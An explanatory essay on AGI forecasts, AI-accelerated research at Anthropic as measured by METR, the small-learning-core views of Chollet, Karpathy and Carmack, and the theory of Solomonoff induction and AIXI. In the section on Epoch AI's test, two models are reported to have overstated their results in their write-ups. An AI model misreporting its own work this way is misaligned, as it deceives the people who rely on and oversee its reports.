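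The group has moved its dates earlier during 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses another milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
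| February 2026 | Thomas Kwa | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Kwa, of METR, built a simpler version of the model with only eight parameters. His forecast date is several years later than the others, but he made the forecast in February, before most of the year's evidence was available. The November forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress. None of these milestones is AGI. An AI researcher that could replace everyone at Anthropic might build AGI soon afterwards, but the time between the two needs a separate forecast.

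The group moved its dates in November because of one report.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

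The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Readers also cannot check much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

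Still, METR had little reason to exaggerate, and its staff had not expected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic was more careful, saying in a securities filing in early November only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

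Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's numbers that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which they get by adding about 80% of the extra 0.9 to a baseline of 1. This puts the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The estimate is a sharp reversal from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%.

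### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labour would have to speed up about 10 times to double the pace of AI progress. Effective compute depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The requirement rises further because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

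Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but people are not reliable judges of their own productivity. Other estimates of the conversion are lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that speeding up labour 4 times would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. In a July analysis, METR (2026) guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as fast would double the overall speed of research and development. Because these estimates differ, we can't tell how much work AI is doing from the speed of progress alone.

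There is also a dispute about the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But a company also uses computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models algorithmic progress as

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

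If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had good reason to give them more computing power for their experiments. Assuming it did, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Roughly, when labour and computing power grow together, labour supplies 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic would have wanted to do, and the public evidence doesn't show how much research compute Anthropic added. One could also say that AI caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile. The distinction matters for a forecast because compute costs money and needs chips, so acceleration that comes from adding compute may be harder to sustain. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

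### Can AI invent a new method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which directly tested whether models can make discoveries, as opposed to speeding up research. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent methods.

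This doesn't contradict METR's findings. An AI system can write code, run experiments and fix bugs for a researcher who supplies the important ideas, and that could easily double the pace of progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Epoch AI's test covers only one method, and AI's record in mathematics this year is a reason to doubt that the weakness will last. For now, the evidence that AI speeds up known kinds of research is stronger than the evidence that it finds new kinds of learning algorithm.

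### What a small undiscovered core would do to the trend

All these models treat algorithmic progress as fairly smooth, an assumption that would not fit well with a small, undiscovered learning core. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, which grows eighteenfold a year as in the earlier example. The trend reaches that level in about 2.4 years. If someone discovers a learner tomorrow that is 100 times as efficient, only a factor of 10 remains, which takes less than ten months. A discovery five years from now would come after the trend had already produced AGI.

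This example assumes that current methods would eventually produce AGI. If AGI instead requires the undiscovered core, no amount of effective compute is enough, and the date of AGI depends on when the core is discovered. A small core could therefore make AGI come sooner or later than the trend suggests. A modeller could add a yearly probability of discovery, but would have to estimate it from something other than the trend, such as a researcher's count of the missing insights.

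Defenders of trend models reply that this worry is mostly hypothetical, because past gains came from many modest improvements that average out into a steady rate. Recent data partly supports them. Researchers began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. This was about as large a change of method as the field has had in years, yet METR's data show a steeper line rather than a sudden leap. The doubling time fell to 89 days for models released since 2024, against 196 days for the whole period. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. But nobody could have worked out from the earlier line when it would bend, and the difference between those two doubling times shifts the dates in the table of task lengths by more than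 two years.

The longer record gives less support to the view that progress came from many small improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested this view by removing individual innovations from small language models and measuring the loss in efficiency. The innovations they removed explained less than a 10-fold gain, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grew as models got larger. The average rate of progress looked smooth partly because companies took years to build computers big enough to benefit from the transformer.

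That delay lets forecasters see a new method spreading before it has its full effect, so trend forecasts work tolerably well even when progress comes in jumps. With a compact core, forecasters might not get the same warning. If it needed much less data and computing power, its discoverers could run it at full strength on existing machines.

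## Researchers who predict a small core, and how they reach a date

François Chollet, Andrej Karpathy and John Carmack, the lead programmer of the games Doom and Quake, all expect a compact learning core, and each has given a date for AGI or something close to it. Chollet and Carmack estimate the core's size in lines of source code, while Karpathy estimates the size of a trained network.

| Researcher | What is small | Size | What the count leaves out | Forecast |
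|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmack | Source code | Tens of thousands of lines | Libraries, whatever the system learns | 60% chance of "initial success" by 2030 (given in 2023) |
| Chollet | Source code | Under 10,000 lines | A large knowledge store | AGI around 2030 (March 2026) |
| Karpathy | A trained network with few facts in it | About a billion parameters | Training code, facts it looks up | About a decade (October 2025) |

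Only Carmack gets much of his date from the size.

### Chollet and the shortest program

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced their research lab Ndea in January 2025. It works on program synthesis, searching for a program that fits a set of examples instead of adjusting the weights of a network. This differs from AI coding agents, which are neural networks that write programs for people to use. Ndea wants a program to do the job that the neural network does now.

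Many programs will explain any set of examples, so the search needs a way to choose among them. According to Summify, Ndea follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Suppose a telescope records 1,000 positions of a planet at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits in all. A 500-bit program for an elliptical orbit gets each position nearly right, and correcting its errors takes 2 bits per reading, for a total of 2,500 bits. A program that reproduces every reading exactly, including the wobble of the telescope, needs no corrections but takes 12,000 bits, and it would be no better at predicting where the planet goes next.

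Finding the short program is the hard part. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which works because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, so the training software can work out which way to adjust every weight. In a program, changing one plus sign to a minus sign can make correct code useless, and a program one symbol away from correct may look no better than a random one. Chollet proposes replacing gradient descent with "symbolic descent", which would have to find some other signal that a program is getting closer to correct.

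Without such a signal, there are too many candidates to test. An invented language with 50 basic operations has about 10¹⁷ programs that are ten steps long, and a computer testing a million a second would need around 3,000 years to try them all. If the system already has a library of 500 useful routines, and three of them in the right order solve the problem, there are only 125 million combinations, which the same computer could test in about two minutes. If a neural network can also narrow each choice to ten likely routines, 1,000 candidates remain.

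Chollet's plan uses both shortcuts. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a system in which deep learning extracts reusable abstractions from massive datasets and stores them in a library. For each new problem, the network selects promising abstractions, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. The system then adds any useful discoveries to the library. Chollet thinks intelligence needs two kinds of abstraction, quick recognition of things that look alike and slower discovery of shared structure in things that look different.

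In this design, much of what makes the search fast is outside the 10,000 lines. The library speeds up the search and the network that guides it speeds it up more, and both come from a great deal of data. Chollet's claim allows for this, but it is less startling than it sounds, because a short program that needs a large library and a well-trained network may be about as hard to get working as a long program.

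He expects the code to be short by analogy with the scientific method, which can be stated briefly and has produced an enormous body of knowledge. He thinks human intelligence is messy, but that a machine could implement the principles behind it without copying the biology. He also believes the field has barely explored other approaches. He thinks companies might have had comparable breakthroughs if they had put comparable resources into genetic algorithms or neglected research from the 1970s and 1980s. He may be right, but some of that research is neglected because people tried it for years and it didn't work.

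Summify's summary says he gave Ndea a 10 to 15% chance of "immediate success", so the figure may not be his estimate of the chance that the approach will ever work. The wording may also be inexact, since the summary spells the company's name "NDIA" throughout.

Chollet's date has little to do with any of this. He expected AGI to arrive at about the time of ARC-AGI-6 or 7, his own future benchmarks. The second version came out in 2025 and the third in 2026, so at one a year the sixth would appear in 2029 and the seventh in 2030. The forecast therefore looks like a judgement about how many more rounds of tests the industry needs, given its current pace and spending. In August 2025 he told Patel that he had cut his estimate from about ten years to about five. The cut followed a general advance in AI models, which had started to adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them, and was unrelated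 to Ndea.

He does think the choice of research direction affects the date. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, he argued that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, because it led other companies to stop publishing their best work and drew so much attention to language models.

Chollet's case for a new kind of learner was stronger when deep learning models were failing his tests. Knoop and Chollet wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) that deep learning was not enough to beat the benchmark. The Decoder reports that in 2025 GPT-4.5 still scored only about 10% on the first version and 0% on the second. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to the maximum score on the third. Chollet can fairly reply that models improved only when they began to search for solutions during the test, which he regards as a form of program synthesis. But if large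 networks can learn to do that search themselves, AGI may not need Ndea's version of it. Astra's result does not weaken his argument for efficiency, because Astra is a large model.

### Karpathy and the cognitive core

In a June 2025 post, Karpathy described his cognitive core as a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for greater ability. It wouldn't have memorised when William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look up the date.

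Karpathy gave the figure of a billion in his interview with Patel. He argues that a random web document is mostly junk, such as stock tickers and spam, and that models have to be huge partly because they compress all of it, so most of their capacity goes to memory. If developers used today's models to filter the training data down to the parts that teach thinking, he says, a much smaller network could learn from it, probably with help from a larger model whose answers it imitates (distillation). Models also do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet, and Karpathy suspects they might do better with less knowledge to fall back on.

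Patel objected that a billion parameters is too many. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, outperforms the original GPT-4, which reportedly had more than a trillion. He asked why, if models can shrink that much in a couple of years, the core would still need a billion parameters in ten years rather than tens of millions or fewer. Karpathy answered that it should surely take a billion parameters to do something interesting. He allowed that the core might be somewhat smaller, but said that a model needs some knowledge to think with because it can't look up everything.

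Neither Patel nor Karpathy had much evidence. Patel's trend shows that early large models were wasteful, but not how much will be left when the waste is gone. Karpathy's billion is a round number based on intuition. Their estimates differ by at least a factor of a hundred, even though both believe in a small core.

Karpathy was looking about 20 years ahead when he imagined a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model, so the small core might arrive well after AGI. This fits his expectation that developers will build a large model first, then produce the small one by working out which parts they can remove.

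Karpathy estimated the decade separately. He was originally responding to the claim that 2025 would be "the year of agents", and he was estimating when an employer would choose an agent over an employee or an intern, rather than when AGI in general would arrive. He said agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using computers, and couldn't remember what someone had told them. When Patel asked why this would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

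This is a frank description of an intuition, but nobody else can check the steps. Karpathy's examples explain why he leans toward a later date. Around 2013 much of the field turned to training agents on Atari games, which he considers a misstep that OpenAI also made in its early years. His own project there was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It rarely reached a reward by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Similar agents work today because developers build them on language models, which already represent a great deal about the world. He concludes that people repeatedly tried to build the complete system too early.

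He also doubts the most ambitious version of the small core, a single algorithm that could start from nothing and learn everything from the internet. He said that such an algorithm would be incredible, but that he wasn't sure it existed and that animals are no proof of it. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of its birth, so evolution must have built in a lot before any learning began.

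More than a year of his decade has passed. In the spring of 2026 he published *Sequoia Ascent 2026*, an AI-written summary of one of his talks. He had read the summary and thought it was fine. It says that AI has crossed a new threshold and that language models are becoming "a new programmable layer for digital work". The summary sounds more impressed with AI than he was in October 2025, when he said that agents didn't work well enough to replace an intern.

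### Whether intelligence is mostly content

A small core is plausible only if the part of a mind that learns is simple compared with what it learns, and if it can acquire the rest mostly on its own. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that it can't. He debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They argued about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, and much of the argument depended on whether a mind's power lies in its architecture or its content.

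Yudkowsky put more weight on the mind's architecture. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, and the two species separated only a few million years ago, yet humans have been to the moon. He concluded that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do.

Hanson read the same history differently. For most of their existence people were not much more powerful than other animals. They pulled ahead because they could copy useful knowledge from one another, so tools, techniques and institutions accumulated over generations. By analogy, he expected AI to improve as many organisations slowly added many separate pieces of knowledge. He had some sympathy for Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Cyc eventually contained tens of millions of statements but never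 came close to general intelligence. That is evidence against writing the content by hand, but not against Hanson's view that content matters.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence for the importance of architecture, since the program hadn't needed centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that it was one narrow task. Go suits a small learner unusually well, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play millions of games in simulation.

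Language models provide evidence for both sides. One fairly simple network design now handles law, chemistry and programming, which would surprise someone who expected each subject to need its own design. But the network is useless until it has been trained on trillions of words that people wrote, which are the accumulated content Hanson was talking about.

Their disagreement used to have clear implications for dates. In 2012 Hanson asked some AI specialists how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, and at that rate the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. The calculation assumes that AI systems keep gaining content only as fast as researchers can supply it. A language model absorbs much of the written record in months, so someone can now agree with Hanson about what intelligence consists of and still expect AGI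 soon.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, held a view that is harder to reconcile with a small core. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple mechanisms that are unintelligent individually but produce intelligence together. He wrote that the mind's power comes from their diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle", which would mean there is no master algorithm to find.

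Minsky's view doesn't rule out a fairly short program. Three hundred mechanisms of 200 lines each would come to 60,000 lines, which is close to Carmack's figure, though six times Chollet's. But someone would have to discover all three hundred mechanisms, unless a learning process could discover them instead. Karpathy thinks something like this already happens when training on internet text creates small circuits inside a network. If he's right, short code could produce a mind as complicated as Minsky thought it was.

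Part of the dispute is about what intelligence is for. The Decoder reports that Chollet contrasts Minsky, who saw AI as getting machines to do human tasks, with John McCarthy, who saw it as getting them to handle problems they haven't been prepared for. Chollet sides with McCarthy. Learned content matters a great deal for known tasks, since even a brilliant person can't work as a surgeon without training. For unfamiliar problems the learner itself matters more, so people who define AGI by jobs and people who define it by novelty will tend to disagree about the size of the core before looking at any evidence.

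### Carmack and the missing insights

Carmack left his job as chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus in 2019 to work on AGI, and in 2022 he raised $20 million for Keen Technologies. That summer, he said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that the code for AGI would be tens of thousands of lines, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it, unlike a web browser or an operating system. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

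His main reasons were the size of the genome and the recent history of machine learning, in which the ideas behind the largest advances look simple in hindsight. Many programmers would recognise his intuition about code, but AI code is short because it relies on an enormous amount of other people's code to make it convenient and fast. Earlier in the interview, Carmack said that a Python programmer can now import a few things and do what nobody on earth could do ten years before. He added that an ordinary loop in Python can run up to a million times slower than the same operation on a graphics chip.

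In February 2023, John Carmack told the magazine Dallas Innovates that he saw a 60% chance of initial success by 2030. He has compared that first success to a small child, a recognisable mind that would still need years of teaching and engineering. When he announced a partnership with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton that September, the target for 2030 was a prototype showing "signs of life". His 60% is therefore for an earlier event than the ones Chollet and Karpathy are forecasting, and any list of AGI dates that includes all three should note the difference.

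Carmack is also doing roughly what Karpathy called a misstep. In a talk at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton in May 2025, he showed a robot that plays Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a physical joystick. He described several problems as unsolved, including how to get a system to learn one game after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Karpathy would say that such a system needs the knowledge of a language model before it can make progress. If Carmack succeeds without one, that will be much better evidence for a small core than anything either of them has said.

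### Turning a count of insights into a date

Carmack's count of missing insights suggests a simple way to calculate a date, although he didn't present it as a formula. Suppose that insights arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, so that the number arriving in t years follows a Poisson distribution. If AGI needs k of them, the chance of having enough is

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ e^(−rt) (rt)^i / i!, summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

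There are eight years from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2030. If six insights are missing and one arrives every two years on average (r = 0.5), the expected number in that time is four, and the chance of getting at least six is about 21%. To reach Carmack's 60%, r has to be about 0.79, or one insight every 15 months. Since he said "fewer than six", it may be fairer to use five. The chance at r = 0.5 is then 37%, and reaching 60% takes an r of about 0.65.

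The table gives the chance of success by the end of 2030, followed by the median year.

| Insights per year | 3 missing | 6 missing | 12 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% (2033) | 2% (2045) | Under 0.1% (2069) |
| 0.5 | 76% (2028) | 21% (2034) | 0.1% (2046) |
| 0.79 | 95% (2026) | 60% (2030) | 3% (2037) |
| 1 | 99% (2025) | 81% (2028) | 11% (2034) |

The median ranges from 2025 to 2069 across the table, and a sensible person could have believed any of the table's values in 2023. Halving the rate doubles the median wait, and doubling the number of missing insights slightly more than doubles it. Someone who knew both to within a factor of two, which would be impressively precise, would still know almost nothing about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

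Past progress gives some idea of the rate. Karpathy told Patel that in about 15 years he had lived through perhaps two or three "seismic shifts" that changed what the whole field was working on. That is at most 0.2 a year, and at 0.2 the chance of six by the end of 2030 is below 1%. Carmack presumably meant insights smaller than a seismic shift. But if smaller insights count, more of them are probably missing, so a forecaster who raises the rate also has to reconsider the number missing.

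The rate of insights probably isn't steady either, because AI is now speeding up AI research. If the rate starts at 0.5 insights a year and grows by 10% a year, the expected number over the eight years rises from four to six, and the chance of getting at least six rises from 21% to 55%. Modest growth in the pace of research affects the result about as much as any other assumption. It is much less certain whether AI speeds up new ideas and not just experiments, for the reasons Epoch AI found in its test.

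A less obvious assumption has the opposite effect. The formula counts any six insights, but AGI would need a particular six, and finding five of them doesn't make the sixth easier to find. Suppose each of the six arrives independently, after an average wait of 12 years. The field then starts out finding one every two years, as before, but the chance of having all six in eight years is (1 − e^(−8/12))⁶, or about 1.3%. For a 60% chance, the average wait for each insight would have to be 3.2 years. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can move to the remaining problems as they solve the others, which they can't easily do if they don't yet know what those problems are.

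The forecast is now about halfway through its eight years. At a rate of 0.79 insights a year, about three of the six should have arrived. If three have, the chance of the other three arriving by the end of 2030 is about 61%. If none has, the chance of all six arriving by then is about 10%. But Carmack did not list the six insights, so nobody can say whether the reasoning models of the past two years supplied one of them, several, or none.

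## What the mathematics of short programs shows

Chollet expects the code for AGI to be short partly by analogy with the scientific method, and Carmack partly by analogy with the genome. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics, studies short programs directly. Decades ago, researchers in this field wrote a completely general learner as a single formula, although no computer can run it.

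The field's basic measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed computer. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A random thousand-digit number typically has a complexity of about 3,300 bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole number.

### Predicting with every program at once

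Ray Solomonoff, one of the field's founders, published his theory of prediction in 1964. The task is to look at the beginning of a string of 0s and 1s and give a probability for the next symbol. Solomonoff induction works like this:

1. List every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the total weight. The result is the probability of a 1.
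4. When the next symbol arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong, and repeat.

In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x). The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one.

Suppose the symbols so far are 010101, and only two programs fit them. Program A writes 01 forever and is 10 bits long. Program B writes 01 three times and then 1 forever, and is 14 bits long because it needs a number and an extra instruction. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/16,384, so A has 16 times the weight of B. A writes 0 next and B writes 1, so the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. The next symbol will rule out one of the programs, and the other will have all the weight from then on.

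Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the weights from treating all programs of the same length equally, rather than from an arbitrary preference for simplicity. Suppose we run every possible 20-bit string as a program, ignoring any unused bits at the end. Of these strings, 1,024 begin with program A and 64 begin with program B, again a ratio of 16 to 1. Equivalently, a program's weight, 2^(−length), is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit.

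The full method uses infinitely many programs, including "write 1 a million times, then write 0". Some programs with such exceptions always remain, but most have little weight because they have to specify where the pattern breaks. Oddly, the method gives a 0 a higher probability after a million 1s than after 982,093, because a million takes fewer bits to specify. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend the difference as reasonable caution about simple numbers.

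### The bound on prediction errors

Solomonoff later proved that his method needs surprisingly few observations. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter states the result in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003):

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K, plus a constant.

The error at each step is the difference between the method's probability and the true probability. The environment is the process that generates the symbols, K is its Kolmogorov complexity, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. In the two-program example, if B is the true source, the only error comes at the seventh symbol. Its square is (16/17)², or about 0.89, which is below the bound of 4.9 for a 14-bit environment.

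The total error over infinitely many predictions is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. This holds for any environment that a computer could generate, even if the learner starts with no information about what kind of environment it is in.

But K is the complexity of the environment, so a shorter learner does not reduce it. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that in an environment without randomness, the number of errors is of the order of K. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one detailed image, with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound allows about a million errors while the image appears for the first time. After that, the learner only has to copy the image, and the bound on further errors is very small.

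Much of what a person knows is like the first showing of that image. Suppose a language pairs 20,000 words with 20,000 meanings arbitrarily. Specifying the right pairing takes about 257,000 bits, and no learning algorithm can work it out without that information. The information has to come from experience or a teacher, unless a programmer builds it in.

A small core therefore leaves the complexity of the world to be learned or built in, which is consistent with Chollet's plan to pair short code with a large knowledge store. It also makes the boundary between code and knowledge partly a matter of choice. Hutter observes that designers can give his ideal learner extra knowledge in its first few observations instead of its code, and calls the boundary between implementation and training "unsharp".

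### AIXI and the choice of action

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend it to an agent that acts and receives rewards. At step k, AIXI takes the action

a_k = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−length(q)).

Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the observations that could follow. The r terms are the rewards from now until the final step m. The last sum runs over every program q that could be the environment because it would turn the agent's actions into exactly those observations and rewards. AIXI considers every plan, calculates its average reward across all environments that fit the past, giving simpler environments more weight, and takes the first step of the best plan.

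Suppose AIXI can press either of two buttons on each turn. The safe button always gives a reward of 1. The risky button gives 0 in environment P and 4 in environment Q. Q's program is two bits longer than P's, so AIXI treats P as four times as likely. With one press left, AIXI chooses the safe button, because the risky one gives only 0.8 on average. With ten presses left, it tries the risky button first. There is an 80% chance that it gets nothing, switches to the safe button and collects 9, and a 20% chance that it stays with the risky button and collects 40. The average is 15.2, compared with 10 for pressing the safe button every time. AIXI therefore explores when doing so raises its expected total reward, although its formula has no separate term for exploration.

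Acting is harder than predicting, however, and Hutter shows that no useful error bound based on K alone holds for agents that act. If a lock has a 40-bit combination and the agent can only try combinations one at a time, it may need about a trillion attempts. In another of his examples, the first action sends the agent permanently to heaven or hell. The agent has no evidence about which action leads where, and it can't correct a mistake. For such problems, a short general learner needs hints from someone who already knows the environment.

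#### Why no computer can run it

The formula is short because it refers to every program without specifying how to check them. A computer would have to check them, and some programs run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be about to print the right symbol or may never print again, so the computer can never finish the list of programs that fit.

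As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, and Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this ratio does not steadily improve. AIXI is even harder to approximate. Hutter originally described it as "asymptotically computable", but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no finite computation can approximate it. They also found a version that achieves nearly the best expected reward and that a computer can approach in the limit.

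Hutter also designed a computable agent, AIXItl, by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. It considers every agent program of up to l bits for which a proof of limited length shows that the program never overestimates its expected reward. In each cycle, it runs each of these programs for t steps and follows the one with the highest estimate. By this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any agent within the limits that has such a proof. Its own code is tiny because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits.

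AIXItl is the closest the theory comes to proving that a small core exists. If some program of l bits, running for time t per cycle, is generally intelligent and can justify its choices, a much shorter program can match it. But the shorter program takes about 2^l × t per cycle. For a program of 10,000 lines, or 3.2 million bits by the earlier conversion, 2^l has about 963,000 digits. The claim that "AGI fits in 10,000 lines" is therefore close to trivial without a limit on running time.

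### Computable relatives

The minimum description length principle, which Ndea uses, is related to Solomonoff induction but is more practical because it considers a restricted set of models and codes that a computer can handle, rather than every program. It normally keeps only the model that gives the shortest total description, so in the two-program example it would use A's prediction and ignore B's. Researchers have also built systems that apply description length to ARC puzzles. The method's generality depends on which codes the designer includes, and it can need considerably more data than Solomonoff induction.

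Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, looks for a program that solves a given problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, also by Hutter, describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^i × 2^(−length(p)) steps, checks any answers, and moves on to the next phase if none is right. Short programs get most of the time, but every program gets a turn eventually. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total as

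search time ≈ 2^length × the running time of the fastest program that solves the problem.

Unlike Solomonoff induction, the search stops as soon as it finds a correct answer. But each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. The table is based on a program that needs 1,000 steps and a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

| Length of the program | Approximate search time |
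|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years |

A 40-character line of code takes up 320 bits, and good compression might reduce it to 80. A supercomputer a billion times faster than the one in the table could then find a single line by exhaustive search in about 38 years, but it could not find two lines in any practical amount of time. A program of 10,000 lines is therefore far too long to find this way, although it is short compared with an operating system.

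Levin search also needs a quick way to check answers. Checking whether a number divides another takes an instant, but checking whether a program is a good general learner means letting it learn many things. A search for AGI would repeat that test for every candidate.

The short program may be too slow to use even when someone knows it. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard method that relies on the product of two large prime numbers. A few lines of code can recover the message by trying every possible factor, but they would take hopelessly long to run. Levin proposed a measure that accounts for running time by adding its logarithm to the program's length. By this measure, a program that is one bit longer but twice as fast is equally good.

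People can still find a 10,000-line program. Programmers often write programs of that length, and they know what the parts are for, test them separately and reuse old code. The 2^length factor applies to searching without such knowledge. According to Hutter's guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Jürgen Schmidhuber made practical versions of Levin search that use some of the same methods, such as reusing subroutines from easier problems.

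### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no computable predictor can be as general and elegant as Solomonoff's. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited data, time and memory, and only has to stop making mistakes eventually.

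The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence to defeat it:

1. Ask the predictor for the first symbol and write down the opposite.
2. Show it the sequence so far, ask for the next symbol, and again write down the opposite.
3. Continue forever. The predictor is wrong every time.

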